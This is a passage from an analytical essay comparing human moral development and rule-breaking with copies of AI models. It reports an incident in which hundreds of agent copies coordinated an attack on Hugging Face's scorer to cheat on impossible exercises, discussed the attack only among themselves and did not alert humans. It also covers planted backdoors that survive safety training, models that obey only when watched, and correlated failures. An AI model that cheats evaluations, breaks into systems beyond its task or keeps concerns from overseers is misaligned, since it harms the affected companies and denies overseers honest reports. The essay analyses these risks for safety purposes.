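At least three things could explain why so many agents joined. First, nearly all of them were the same model. About 95% of those involved in the attack were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI described as highly persistent, and about 5% were copies of the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. If training had left the research model with a weak constraint against cheating, every copy would have had the same weakness.

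The agents were also in the same predicament. Most of those that looked for a way to cheat had been given an impossible exercise. A thousand unrelated people might also start to cheat if they believed they would otherwise fail.

Finally, the agents influenced one another. A new agent found instructions, results and hundreds of other agents already at work. Some agents assigned tasks to others or pressured them. One urged another to give up its own chance of passing because the experiment would help hundreds of others. The copies wrote the shared document themselves, whereas the danger in the last section was that somebody might send the same document to every copy.

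We can't separate these explanations using this incident, because nearly all the agents that joined had the same weights, a similar problem and access to the same messages. Researchers would have to change one thing at a time, as Milgram did. They could give the research model only exercises that are possible, remove the message board, or put several unrelated models on the board together. The attack also involved GPT-5.6 Sol, so it was not confined to one set of weights, but that model comes from the same company. Wijk and colleagues do not say whether its copies were more or less likely to join, and they did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training. One researcher told them that agents had learned to collaborate in some of their training, which might make them quicker to follow one another.

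Even "persuasion" combines two effects. The board told agents how to attack Hugging Face, and it may also have made them more willing to do so. In the traffic-light experiments, watching others break the rule could only affect willingness, because everyone already knew how to go through a red light. Many of the agents probably could not have carried out the attack alone, however willing they were.

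### The agents' reasons

The agents wrote out their reasoning before they acted, so the transcripts include their stated reasons. The investigators had AI classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, but nobody checked the classifications carefully. Each agent could have several reasons. The AI classified 97 as seeking information about the scorer or access to it, 89 as seeking solutions or records of other agents' attempts, 25 as doing a job that another agent had assigned, and 21 as trying to help the others.

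Agents often acknowledged that the attack was outside their task, and some asked whether it was ethical. One accepted that it was out of scope but wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Elena could have justified her untested brakes in a similar way. The appeal to peers resembles what Bandura called diffusion of responsibility. Agents that thought it was not their job to report the attack similarly disclaimed responsibility.

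Elena's excuses keep her from seeing that she is doing wrong, but the agents often described the attack accurately and still joined in. In that respect they were more like the psychopathic offenders who could say what was wrong but did it anyway.

However, the agents were often unselfish in helping each other cheat. Many shared discoveries that did nothing for their own scores, and the investigators saw little free riding. Some risked failing their own exercises so that others could learn something. A public goods game with players like these would hardly need punishment.

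The agents had not lost all their constraints. One reportedly refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious. Another continued the attack but refrained from deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines. When an agent asked the others whether it could email a researcher to request access to some data, one vetoed the idea as manipulation of a real person, and the first agent apparently complied. There may have been more refusals, because the investigators checked only 10 to 30 transcripts for signs that agents recognised they were doing something unintended.

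We don't know how far any of these reasons caused the agents' behaviour. The agents wrote their reasoning before they acted, whereas we often can't tell whether a person's excuse came before the act. But a model learns from human writing, so it may produce the excuse a person would give even when something else determines what it does.

Wijk and colleagues searched all the transcripts and found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human. None of them did. Some wrote that reporting was not part of their task. Others wrote that they had no way to report anything, but did not look for one. Some raised their concerns on the message board instead, which only other agents read.

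## Would the ways of containing human rule-breakers work on copies of one AI?

Societies can restrain rule-breakers most easily when the rule-breakers are few, act separately, are no stronger than everyone else and do not run the institutions that judge them. Other people also have to be able to identify them and stop them in time. Copies of one AI model normally meet some of these conditions, but they meet few of them when something affects every copy at once. But a company can do things to a model that no society can do to its citizens, such as correcting all the copies together.

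### Few and separate

In ordinary use, usually only a few copies misbehave. "Calculator hacking", the form of cheating that OpenAI's simulation underestimated most, turned up in about 35 of every 100,000 conversations. If the bank's copies processed 100,000 invoices a day and failed at that rate, its auditors would have 35 cases to investigate. If one misleading letter reached every copy on the same day, the auditors could have tens of thousands. Too many offenders also overwhelmed the inspectors in the bribery example, but corruption spread gradually there, while copies can all start failing at once.

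Human rule-breakers also have to find one another before they can act together, and each risks approaching someone who will report him. Copies with the same weights and the same context tend to do the same thing without communicating. A company can make it harder for copies to plan together, as hundreds of agents did in the attack on Hugging Face, by keeping them apart, but that won't make two copies disagree about the same invoice.

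### Identifying the offender

A company that runs a model on its own servers can record every instruction a copy receives and everything it writes, while police have no such record of a burglar's life. But if the company publishes the weights, anyone can run copies on their own computers, and nobody has a complete list of those copies.

Even with perfect records, finding the copy that failed may achieve little. In Sweden, repeat convictions showed which people were most likely to offend again, but copies of one model have the same weights. If the bank shuts down the copy that approved a false invoice, its replacement will probably approve the same invoice. The failure is evidence about the model or the copy's context.

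### Strength and speed

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) divides AIs into three groups. People can easily control low-power AIs in the long run. Moderate-power AIs could seriously threaten people but would risk heavy losses in a conflict. High-power AIs could win a conflict while losing almost nothing, and would gain nothing from cooperating.

Current models seem to belong mostly to the first group, because they need chips and electricity that people control. But agents that can break into a company like Hugging Face are already stronger than some of their potential victims. Hobbes thought that weak people could always join forces against a strong one, but this is less reassuring if the strong one can also gain numbers by easily copying itself.

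Speed is a more immediate problem. If each of the bank's 10,000 copies approves one false invoice a minute, and the bank takes an hour to notice, the copies will have approved 600,000 of them. A dishonest human clerk would need many years to do that. Once the bank knows, it can stop all its copies within seconds, so most of the damage depends on how long it takes to find out.

### Copies that judge copies

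AI already helps run the institutions that judge AI. A Claude model graded other Claude models in Petrova and Burden's study, and investigators of the July attack needed AI to read the agents' transcripts. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) describes a training method in which one AI grades another's answers against a written set of principles. Researchers have shown that the method can work even when both AIs started as the same model.

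Using one AI model to grade another is cheap and often accurate, but a grader that shares a fault with the model it grades may pass exactly the answers it should reject. This can happen without the model doing anything to influence the grader, whereas a burglar would have to bribe the police to be let off.

### What people can do to a model but not to a person

A company can test a model thousands of times before anyone relies on it, starting each test with a copy that has no memory of earlier tests, which a school can't do with its pupils.

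Researchers can also use representation engineering to search inside a model for patterns of activity that go with a concept such as honesty, and then strengthen or weaken those patterns. Brain scans of psychopathic offenders have offered nothing comparable. But Dung and Mai warn that a model that became deceptive early in training might be able to mislead researchers even with this method.

If the tests find a fault, the company can retrain the model and replace every copy, or withdraw the model altogether. Alexander and Simon (2026) point out in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* that people can suspend an AI, store its weights and current state, and start it again later. They compare this to quarantine or detention before trial, not to execution. A company can reasonably act on weaker evidence than a court needs, because if it suspends a sound model by mistake, it can restart it the next day.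 By contrast, permanently restraining every Swede after a first violent conviction would have included tens of thousands of people who never had a second.

However, faults spread the same way as corrections. Every copy gets the new weights, along with any side effects of the retraining, such as the loss of investment warnings in Han's Korean model. If a company updates its model every month and each update has a 0.5% chance of introducing a serious fault, the chance that at least one such fault reaches every copy within five years is about 26%.

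The company can limit the damage by giving each update to 1% of the copies first. A fault that spoils half their work would then show up in 100 copies instead of 10,000. But a fault that appears once in a million tasks, or only when a certain kind of letter arrives, would probably go unnoticed until all the copies had it.

Withdrawing a model also removes every copy at once. A city that jails a few hundred thieves still has its nurses and bus drivers, but a bank that withdraws its only model has nothing left to approve invoices. Its managers may therefore put up with a fault in the model that they would not tolerate in a single clerk.

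### Do different models fail separately?

The bank could try to avoid shared faults by using models from several companies. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) examines how much the failures of 38 models overlap and whether some combinations are safer than others.

The researchers first measured how differently the models write. Each model answered 100 open-ended prompts repeatedly, and the researchers ran a file-compression program on the answers of every pair of models, separately and together. Compression works by finding repeated patterns, so two texts have many patterns in common if they compress much better together than separately. The researchers also compressed scrambled versions of the answers, to remove similarities that came only from using the same characters.

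The models then took ten standard tests, five times each. For each of the 703 pairs of models, Tieman and Markou counted how often both gave the same wrong answer and corrected for the overlap expected by chance. On their scale, 0 means that two models give the same wrong answer no more often than chance would predict, and 1 means that whenever either model is wrong, both give the same wrong answer.

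Shared failure averaged 0.167 among the pairs of models that wrote most alike and 0.086 among those that wrote least alike, which is 48% lower. Choosing dissimilar models therefore probably helps, but even the most dissimilar ones failed together more often than chance would explain. Similarity in the meaning of their answers made almost no difference (0.141 for the most similar pairs and 0.139 for the least), so a bank that picked two models because their answers seemed to differ in meaning might gain nothing.

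Models that wrote more differently tended to share fewer failures, but the relationship was weak. After allowing for ability and similarity of meaning, the average correlation between difference in writing and shared failure was −0.216 (95% interval −0.309 to −0.122). It was negative on all ten tests, but on six of them, taken alone, it could have been chance. The tests measured things like mathematics and general knowledge, and two models that make the same mistake in algebra may not break the same rules.

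Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, found a reason to expect less independence between models in future. They had seven models each act as a trader in 64 scenarios that varied a share's price, its true value, recent trends and analysts' opinions. They then removed the part of each decision that the gap between price and true value could explain, and checked whether the rest was similar across models.

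The more capable two models were, the more their remaining behaviour correlated. Whether they came from the same company made no significant difference, so buying from a second company may not buy much independence. (The 21 pairs came from only seven models, each of which belongs to six pairs, so this is less evidence than it seems.)

Shared quirks also limit what the bank can gain from averaging many opinions. If σ² is the variance of one model's remaining behaviour and ρ is the average correlation between models, then for *N* models

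variance of the average = (1 − *ρ*)*σ*² / *N* + *ρσ*²

The first part shrinks as the bank adds models, but the second does not. Here the variance was 0.021 for one model and could never fall below 0.010. Ten models would reduce it to about 0.011, compared with about 0.002 if the models were independent.

### When every trader reads the same news

Ross and colleagues then simulated a market for one share over 100 rounds, with AI traders and others who traded at random. The share's true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. The higher the proportion of AI traders, the more closely the price followed this value, so their agreement was useful as long as they had good information.

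In another version, every AI trader received eight comments each round, all falsely claiming that the stated value was 25% to 30% too high and telling the traders to use a lower figure. Pricing errors now rose with the proportion of AI traders, reaching five to seven times the baseline when all the traders were AI. Depending on the model, only 42% to 68% of orders pushed the price towards the true value, compared with all of them when the comments were harmless.

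Each market contained copies of one model, so the experiment did not test whether mixing models would help. But the false comments misled all three models tested, so a mixed market would probably have gone wrong too. Part of the error may have come from the models following instructions in the comments, but a bank whose models all read the same news service would still be at risk.

### Do different safety methods fail together?

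Companies also combine several methods of making one model safe, hoping that the methods won't all fail together. Dung and Mai show how much the risk depends on whether the failures are independent. Suppose a company uses ten methods, each with a 10% chance of failing, and disaster follows only if all ten fail. If the failures are independent, the chance of disaster is one in ten billion. If the methods always fail together, it is 10%, and the company would have done better with a single method that fails 1% of the time.

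They listed seven conditions that might defeat a safety method, such as a sudden jump in AI ability or a model that behaves well in training and badly in new situations. They judged which of these would defeat each of seven methods. Three of the methods are cheap and fit easily into how companies already train models. In one, people rate a model's answers, in another, an AI rates them, and in the third, a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model. They judged that five of the seven conditions would defeat all three of these methods, and that a sixth condition would defeat the last two.

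Other combinations look better in theory. One pairs representation engineering with AI debate, in which two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge. Only one of the seven conditions makes both methods fail: a model carries over its training to new situations in a dangerous way. But that condition makes six of the seven methods fail.

Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and it rests more on argument than measurement. Some entries in their table are debatable even by their own account. For example, the table lists no weakness to deception or collusion for a method in which a person splits hard tasks into easier ones for weaker AIs, but they write that this method may be prone to both. A list of shared weaknesses also doesn't show how likely each condition is. Still, it gives a company good reason not to trust a risk estimate made by multiplying the failure rates of three similar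 methods.

### Could law do the work of shared values?

The economist Robin Hanson argued in 2009 that people should worry less about giving robots the right values and more about sharing a good law with them. He reasoned that someone choosing a country to live in would want neighbours who trade fairly and leave other people's property alone, and would care much less about their answers to a survey on values. Even if robots became far more capable than people, he argued, we could live like pensioners on what we own, as long as the robots kept the peace with us under the same law they used among themselves.

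Powerful robots might respect such a law out of self-interest, for two reasons that both assume many agents who decide separately. First, anyone who wants to rob a minority has to persuade a majority to join in, and the people he approaches may report him. Second, if the robbery succeeds, members of the majority have to worry about becoming the next victims. Copies that all reach the same decision do not have to persuade one another, and a copy has little reason to expect identical copies to turn on it next.

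Salib and Goldstein propose giving highly capable AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. They argue for these rights on the grounds of human safety rather than what AIs deserve. Without rights, an AI whose goals conflict with its owner's can already expect to be switched off or retrained, so the threat of further punishment would do little to deter it. An AI with property would have something to lose, and courts could fine it in proportion to its offence.

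Rights would also allow trade, which makes peace more valuable. In one of their examples, a war between people and AIs would destroy 20% of all resources, and each side would have an even chance of winning the rest. Each side could therefore expect 40% from fighting, but would get 50% from an equal split. Trade would then add to the total. Even an AI that was better than people at every task might pay them to look after its servers if it was short of computing power and had a more valuable use for it. But if it was short of energy, which people also need, it might prefer to do without them.

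Salib and Goldstein would not give AIs a right to reproduce, because an AI that could easily coordinate with many copies of itself might no longer have a reason to cooperate with people. Copies also make fines harder to apply. A court that fines one copy leaves the others as they were, and it first has to decide whether the offender is the copy or the model. (Salib also discusses how to tell one AI from another in a podcast interview, AXRP's *44* (2025).)

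Some proposals for AI rights would remove people's main advantages over AI. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that AIs should own their weights and the computing power they need, and that this right should be as inalienable as people's right to their own bodies. A company would then presumably need a model's consent to correct it. Alexander and Simon argue that even an AI with a right to go on existing could have a compulsory off-switch under American law, since suspension is reversible. They do not think that current language models qualify as persons. Retraining may be harder to reconcile with such a right, because it changes a faulty model instead of only stopping it.

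Law also works only when power is roughly balanced. Chimpanzees could not have protected themselves from people by agreeing on a legal code, and Salib and Goldstein accept that rights would not restrain a high-power AI. They suggest strengthening people's defences and making an AI's rights conditional on duties, such as not improving its own abilities without human oversight. An off-switch that worked only some of the time could still make an attack too risky for a moderate-power AI.

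Finally, courts and police can enforce the law only if most of those who hold power obey it. If copies of one model came to do most of the work in banks, courts and police forces, a single fault shared by the copies could suddenly leave the law-abiding in the minority.

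## How far does the human evidence carry over to trained AI?

Nobody brought up the bank's invoice model, so the evidence about cashiers, twins and prisoners applies to it only by analogy. The analogy supports an argument for caution in five steps:

1. Human moral learning is the best-studied process by which a capable mind acquires moral constraints.
2. It works on most people, but it leaves a wide spread with a tail of failures.
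3. AI training is no more reliable.
4. Copying turns one bad outcome into many.
5. So a high average rate of success is not enough.

The third step is the least certain, and the conclusion holds only for some kinds of harm.

### Is human learning a useful guide?

Human moral development is well studied, but the findings may not apply to AI because the learning process is different. People acquire moral constraints with brains that evolved for life in groups, over years in which others feed, scold and forgive them. A language model learns from text and from rewards for its answers. Learned constraints are also only part of what restrains adults. Diplomats in New York, for example, parked illegally far less often after the city began to take away their diplomatic plates. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues write in *AI alignment is a human problem* that social norms and institutions do not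 yet constrain AI systems.

The AI safety researchers Alex Turner and Quintin Pope argued in 2022 that people are nevertheless the best evidence we have. Human beings are highly intelligent, and many of them care about others, so something in the way they learn must produce that care. Evolution explains where this learning process came from, but not how it works in a child. If researchers understood the process, they might be able to build something similar without repeating evolution, just as engineers used the principles of bird flight to build aircraft that can lift far more than any bird.

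Pope also finds the spread among people encouraging. If caring follows a bell curve, the most caring of 1,024 people will be about 3.2 standard deviations above the average, although picking her out takes only ten yes-or-no choices. If human learning were already close to the limit of how caring it can make anyone, people would differ very little. On this view, the second step of the argument is partly good news, because the variation that includes failures also includes unusually good people.

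But the existence of such people doesn't mean anyone knows how to produce them. Researchers have not found the genes behind callousness, and treatments have hardly reduced it on average. Selection also works only if some of the candidates are good, and none of 1,024 randomly written computer programs would care about anybody.

It also depends on how well we can measure the trait we want. Hartshorne and May's honesty tests correlated with one another at about 0.2. If we picked the top scorer among 1,024 children on one of these tests, we should expect that child to be less than half as far above average in underlying honesty as the most honest child in the group.

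*Alignment via prosocial brain algorithms* proposes a research programme along Turner and Pope's lines. Many AI safety plans rely on a human judge, for example to decide which of two AIs has won a debate. We would not want a psychopath as the judge, so these plans depend on something that most people have and psychopaths lack. The proposal is to identify the brain processes that produce it and build a refined version into AI. One reader objected that a person's decades of dealing with other people may be just as important and much harder to reproduce.

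### Is AI training more reliable than an upbringing?

Developers have several advantages over parents. One is that genes seem to account for roughly half of the variation in callousness between people, and training runs with the same design and data have no equivalent of these genetic differences. Suppose psychopathy follows a bell curve, 0.6% of people are above the cut-off, and genes account for half of the variance. If everyone had average genes, the share above the cut-off would fall to about 0.02%.

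If everyone had the genes of one person whose genetic tendency to psychopathy was two standard deviations above average, about 6% would be above the cut-off. Removing genetic differences therefore makes people more alike without necessarily making them better. People inherit their genes, whereas developers choose a model's design and data, but this helps only if developers know which choices produce firm constraints.

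Developers can also train several models, test them all and discard the bad ones. But the model with the best results may only have been lucky. Suppose a company trains ten models that each fail once in 1,000 tasks on average, and tests each on 1,000 tasks. Each model has a 37% chance of passing every task, so the chance that at least one does is 99%. The company may release that model as the best of the ten, although they are all equally good. It can avoid this mistake by testing the chosen model again on new tasks.

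New tests do not help if they also lack the situations in which the model fails. According to *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026), forecasts like those of Jones and colleagues tend to be too low if the test leaves out a rare kind of input. If a model's behaviour on common inputs is a poor guide to its behaviour on rare ones, no forecast based only on common inputs can work.

*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) shows that a fault can survive training. Canale planted a backdoor in open models of five sizes. A backdoor is a fault that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. When the trainer knew the trigger, 128 to 256 examples were enough to remove the fault. Safety training that did not target the trigger left the fault in place at four of the five sizes. Faults that arise by accident may be easier or harder to remove than planted ones, and Canale makes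 no claim about the most advanced models.

Testing can also favour models that hide their failures. Suppose that out of 100 training runs, 90 produce a model with a firm constraint, nine produce a model that cheats openly, and one produces a model that cheats only when nobody can notice. If the company discards the nine that fail its tests, the share of bad models falls from 10% to about 1%. If it retrains them until they pass, and one of them learns to cheat only when nobody can notice, two of the 100 models are still bad. Either way, testing greatly reduces the number of bad models, but it cannot detect the ones that remain.

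Baum, Binkytė and Jahn (2026) argue in *Norms at a Price* that training with rewards generally has this problem. A developer can penalise only the violations that the scoring system detects, so a model may learn that a forbidden act is penalised only if detected. During training, a model that obeys only when someone might be watching looks the same as one that always obeys. To tell them apart, the developer would have to score unobserved behaviour, which is impossible because scoring behaviour requires observing it.

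A model that obeys only when someone might be watching resembles Jonas, the clerk who stays honest because of the auditors. *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* (2026) adds that such a model could fail even if it were always caught, because a large enough gain could outweigh any penalty. The paper recommends making it impossible to break the rules that no gain should outweigh. For example, a bank could protect its passwords by never giving the model access to them. The paper also says that putting less pressure on a model to reach its goal makes violations rarer. This fits the July attack, where many agents had been given impossible exercises.

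However, parents, too, can punish only what they notice, and many people still behave well when alone. So the argument doesn't rule out that training can produce an unconditional constraint, only that good behaviour in training can prove a model has one. Children may have an advantage over models because, if Blair is right, a boy who hits his sister finds her crying unpleasant whether or not an adult is in the room. Reward training has no equivalent of this reaction unless the model has already acquired something like it from human writing.

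### Copying a good model

Copies of a model share its strengths as well as its faults. If a bank could find the most honest of 1,024 clerks and employ her 10,000 times, it would have better staff than any human bank. The fourth step is therefore a reason to prefer people only if the original is likely to be bad or if its failures would be especially harmful when many copies fail at once.

Copying even a very good clerk is risky, though. Suppose the clerk, Marta, might approve a false expense claim for a colleague with a sick child. Anyone who discovered this could tell all 10,000 copies the same story about having a sick child.

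The bank would also lose the unusually stubborn people at the other end of the spread. Milgram found that people are much more likely to refuse when others refuse first, but if the bank employs only Marta, nobody will object when she doesn't.

### When is a high average not enough?

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) contrasts ordinary AI research, which tries to improve average performance, with safety research, which has to look for the worst cases. A model can perform very well on average and still make a few disastrous errors. The paper argues that the more serious the possible harm, the stronger the evidence of safety should be.

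Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, goes further and claims that "tail risks dominate at scale". He gives three reasons. A rare failure will happen often if people use the system millions of times. A single failure can also spread, for example if an AI learns to copy itself to other computers. And competition may gradually favour AIs that put performance or their own survival ahead of good conduct.

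The first reason is arithmetic, but the other two depend on what future AIs can do and how people use them. None of the three shows that rare failures cause most of the harm, because that also depends on how much harm each failure does. Suppose one kind of failure happens once in 1,000 tasks and costs €10, while another happens once in a million tasks and costs €100,000. The common failure costs an average of one cent per task and the rare one costs ten cents, so the rare one causes most of the loss. If the bank stops its copies from approving more than €1,000 at a time, the rare failure costs an average of only a tenth of a cent per task, and the common one causes most of the loss.

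This is also the best objection to the fifth step. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says that misalignment alone does not establish a danger to civilisation, because limited permissions and effective supervision may contain it. Großmann accepts that many uses of AI do not require perfect behaviour. A high average standard of behaviour may well be enough for a model that can do little damage before someone stops it, but it isn't enough for a model that could cause a disaster in one step, or whose copies could cause one by failing together.

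### Are AIs like psychopaths?

Journalists have often compared AI to psychopaths. Nerantzi (2025), in *“All AIs are Psychopaths”?*, argues that the comparison is useful within limits. She compares subclinical psychopaths, who are callous but not impulsive, with AIs built to choose whatever action best achieves a given goal. She describes both as "amoral yet rational" because they lack emotions such as guilt and compassion but can still pursue their goals effectively.

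Nerantzi does not think that AIs are literally like psychopathic people, who are conscious and could in principle feel guilt, whereas nobody has shown that AIs feel anything. Her main interest is whether someone without moral emotions can be morally or criminally responsible. Part of her evidence is weak because it comes from Blair's small study of moral rules and conventions.

Similar behaviour can have different causes. A drunk man and a man with an ear infection may both stagger, but only the drunk man will be better after a night's sleep. If an AI lies without any sign of guilt, its behaviour resembles a psychopath's, but we can't infer from this why it lies or what would stop it.

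Crable, in *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?*, reports that language models sometimes suggest things that many users would consider amoral, and that a sense of personal vulnerability might help. The reported behaviour resembles that of sociopaths, but the remedy assumes that the models misbehave because they lack a feeling of vulnerability.

Even the likeness in behaviour is incomplete, since callous people seldom make sacrifices for one another as the agents in the July attack did.

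In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes proposes that people have two innate rewards that lead to kindness. "Sympathy Reward" makes it pleasant to think that a friend is happy. "Approval Reward" makes it pleasant when people we like think well of us, and it grows into pride in being honest or helpful. (Lykken's similar idea about pride found little support.) In a comment under *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, Byrnes says that both rewards are probably very weak in sociopaths.

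Byrnes imagines a future AI that learns in roughly the way the human brain does, but without either reward. He expects it to lie, cheat and hide what it has done whenever this serves its goals, because he thinks learning systems are indifferent to others by default and kindness needs a specific cause. He also thinks sympathy alone would not make the AI safe, since an AI that only wanted people to feel good might strap everyone to a table and give them heroin.

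*Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* is most concerned with a much more capable kind of AI than current language models, and predicts that the two will be systematically different. Its argument is about this more capable AI, so it depends on a prediction about how such an AI will learn, and there is little direct evidence about that yet.

A reader commenting on the same essay takes the opposing view, that an AI built by imitating people may keep human-like goals as it becomes more capable. Human writing contains many examples of people comforting friends, resisting temptation and explaining why cruelty is wrong. A model that learns to predict what a kind person would write next may learn something about how kindness works beyond a list of rules. Byrnes agrees that imitation is the main reason current models behave fairly well, but he expects training with rewards to become more important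 and weaken the influence of imitation.

Emergent misalignment suggests that models acquire more than separate rules. If a model had learned each rule separately, training it on wrong answers to trivia questions should not have made it more harmful in other ways. But whatever connects answering correctly with avoiding harm seems easy to damage.

Models also learn bad behaviour from human writing. A commenter on *Current ML systems, like LLMs, probably possess primitive agency at best* lists deceit, flattery, greed and the pursuit of power among the human habits that could make a superintelligent language model dangerous. A person can also know about a feeling without being moved by it. Nerantzi quotes Jack Henry Abbott, a prisoner diagnosed as a psychopath, who wrote that he knew a whole range of emotions only through words, reading and his imagination. A model could likewise write convincingly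 about guilt without anything like guilt affecting what it does.

### Would human values survive great power?

An AI with the values of an ordinary, decent person might still be dangerous if it became powerful enough. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith explores this worry in *An even deeper atheism*. People who agree about everyday questions may want very different things once they can have anything. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, while negative utilitarians want only to reduce suffering. Both can support charity and oppose theft, but with unlimited power, classical utilitarians might fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians might prefer it empty.

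Small differences in values do not always lead to such different results. Suppose two people's ratings of possible futures follow bell curves and correlate at 0.9. If the first person picks her favourite out of a million futures, it will be about 4.9 standard deviations above average by her standards and about 4.4 by the second person's, so it will suit him almost as well. Their values would clash badly only if the correlation broke down among the most extreme futures. Carlsmith says that people who argue that small differences lead to such clashes need to explain much better when and why that would happen. He also thinks that many people would create a far better future than an AI with a worthless goal, such as maximizing the number of paperclips.

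Power could also weaken the constraints themselves. In a dialogue in Byrnes's notes on social drives, a pessimist points out that when Byrnes is tempted to lie, he imagines getting caught and feeling ashamed. A superintelligent AI, the pessimist says, might think of lies that nobody could discover, and then nothing would hold it back. An optimist replies that people also behave well out of pride, and may even care how they would look to a cartoon character, who can't catch them. The pessimist doubts that such pride lasts without real people to disapprove. Byrnes says that he went back and forth on this for a long time.

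The commenter who listed human vices also cites the history of autocracy to argue that giving a human-like mind far more power than anyone else almost always ends badly. This history is some evidence, but autocrats are not typical people, because ruthless people are more likely to seize and keep power. Most parents treat their small children well despite having enormous power over them, and some people go to great trouble for animals that can do nothing for them in return. But parents answer to neighbours, teachers and courts. The studies of cashiers, diners and prisoners have the same limitation, because everyone in them lived among people who could stop them.
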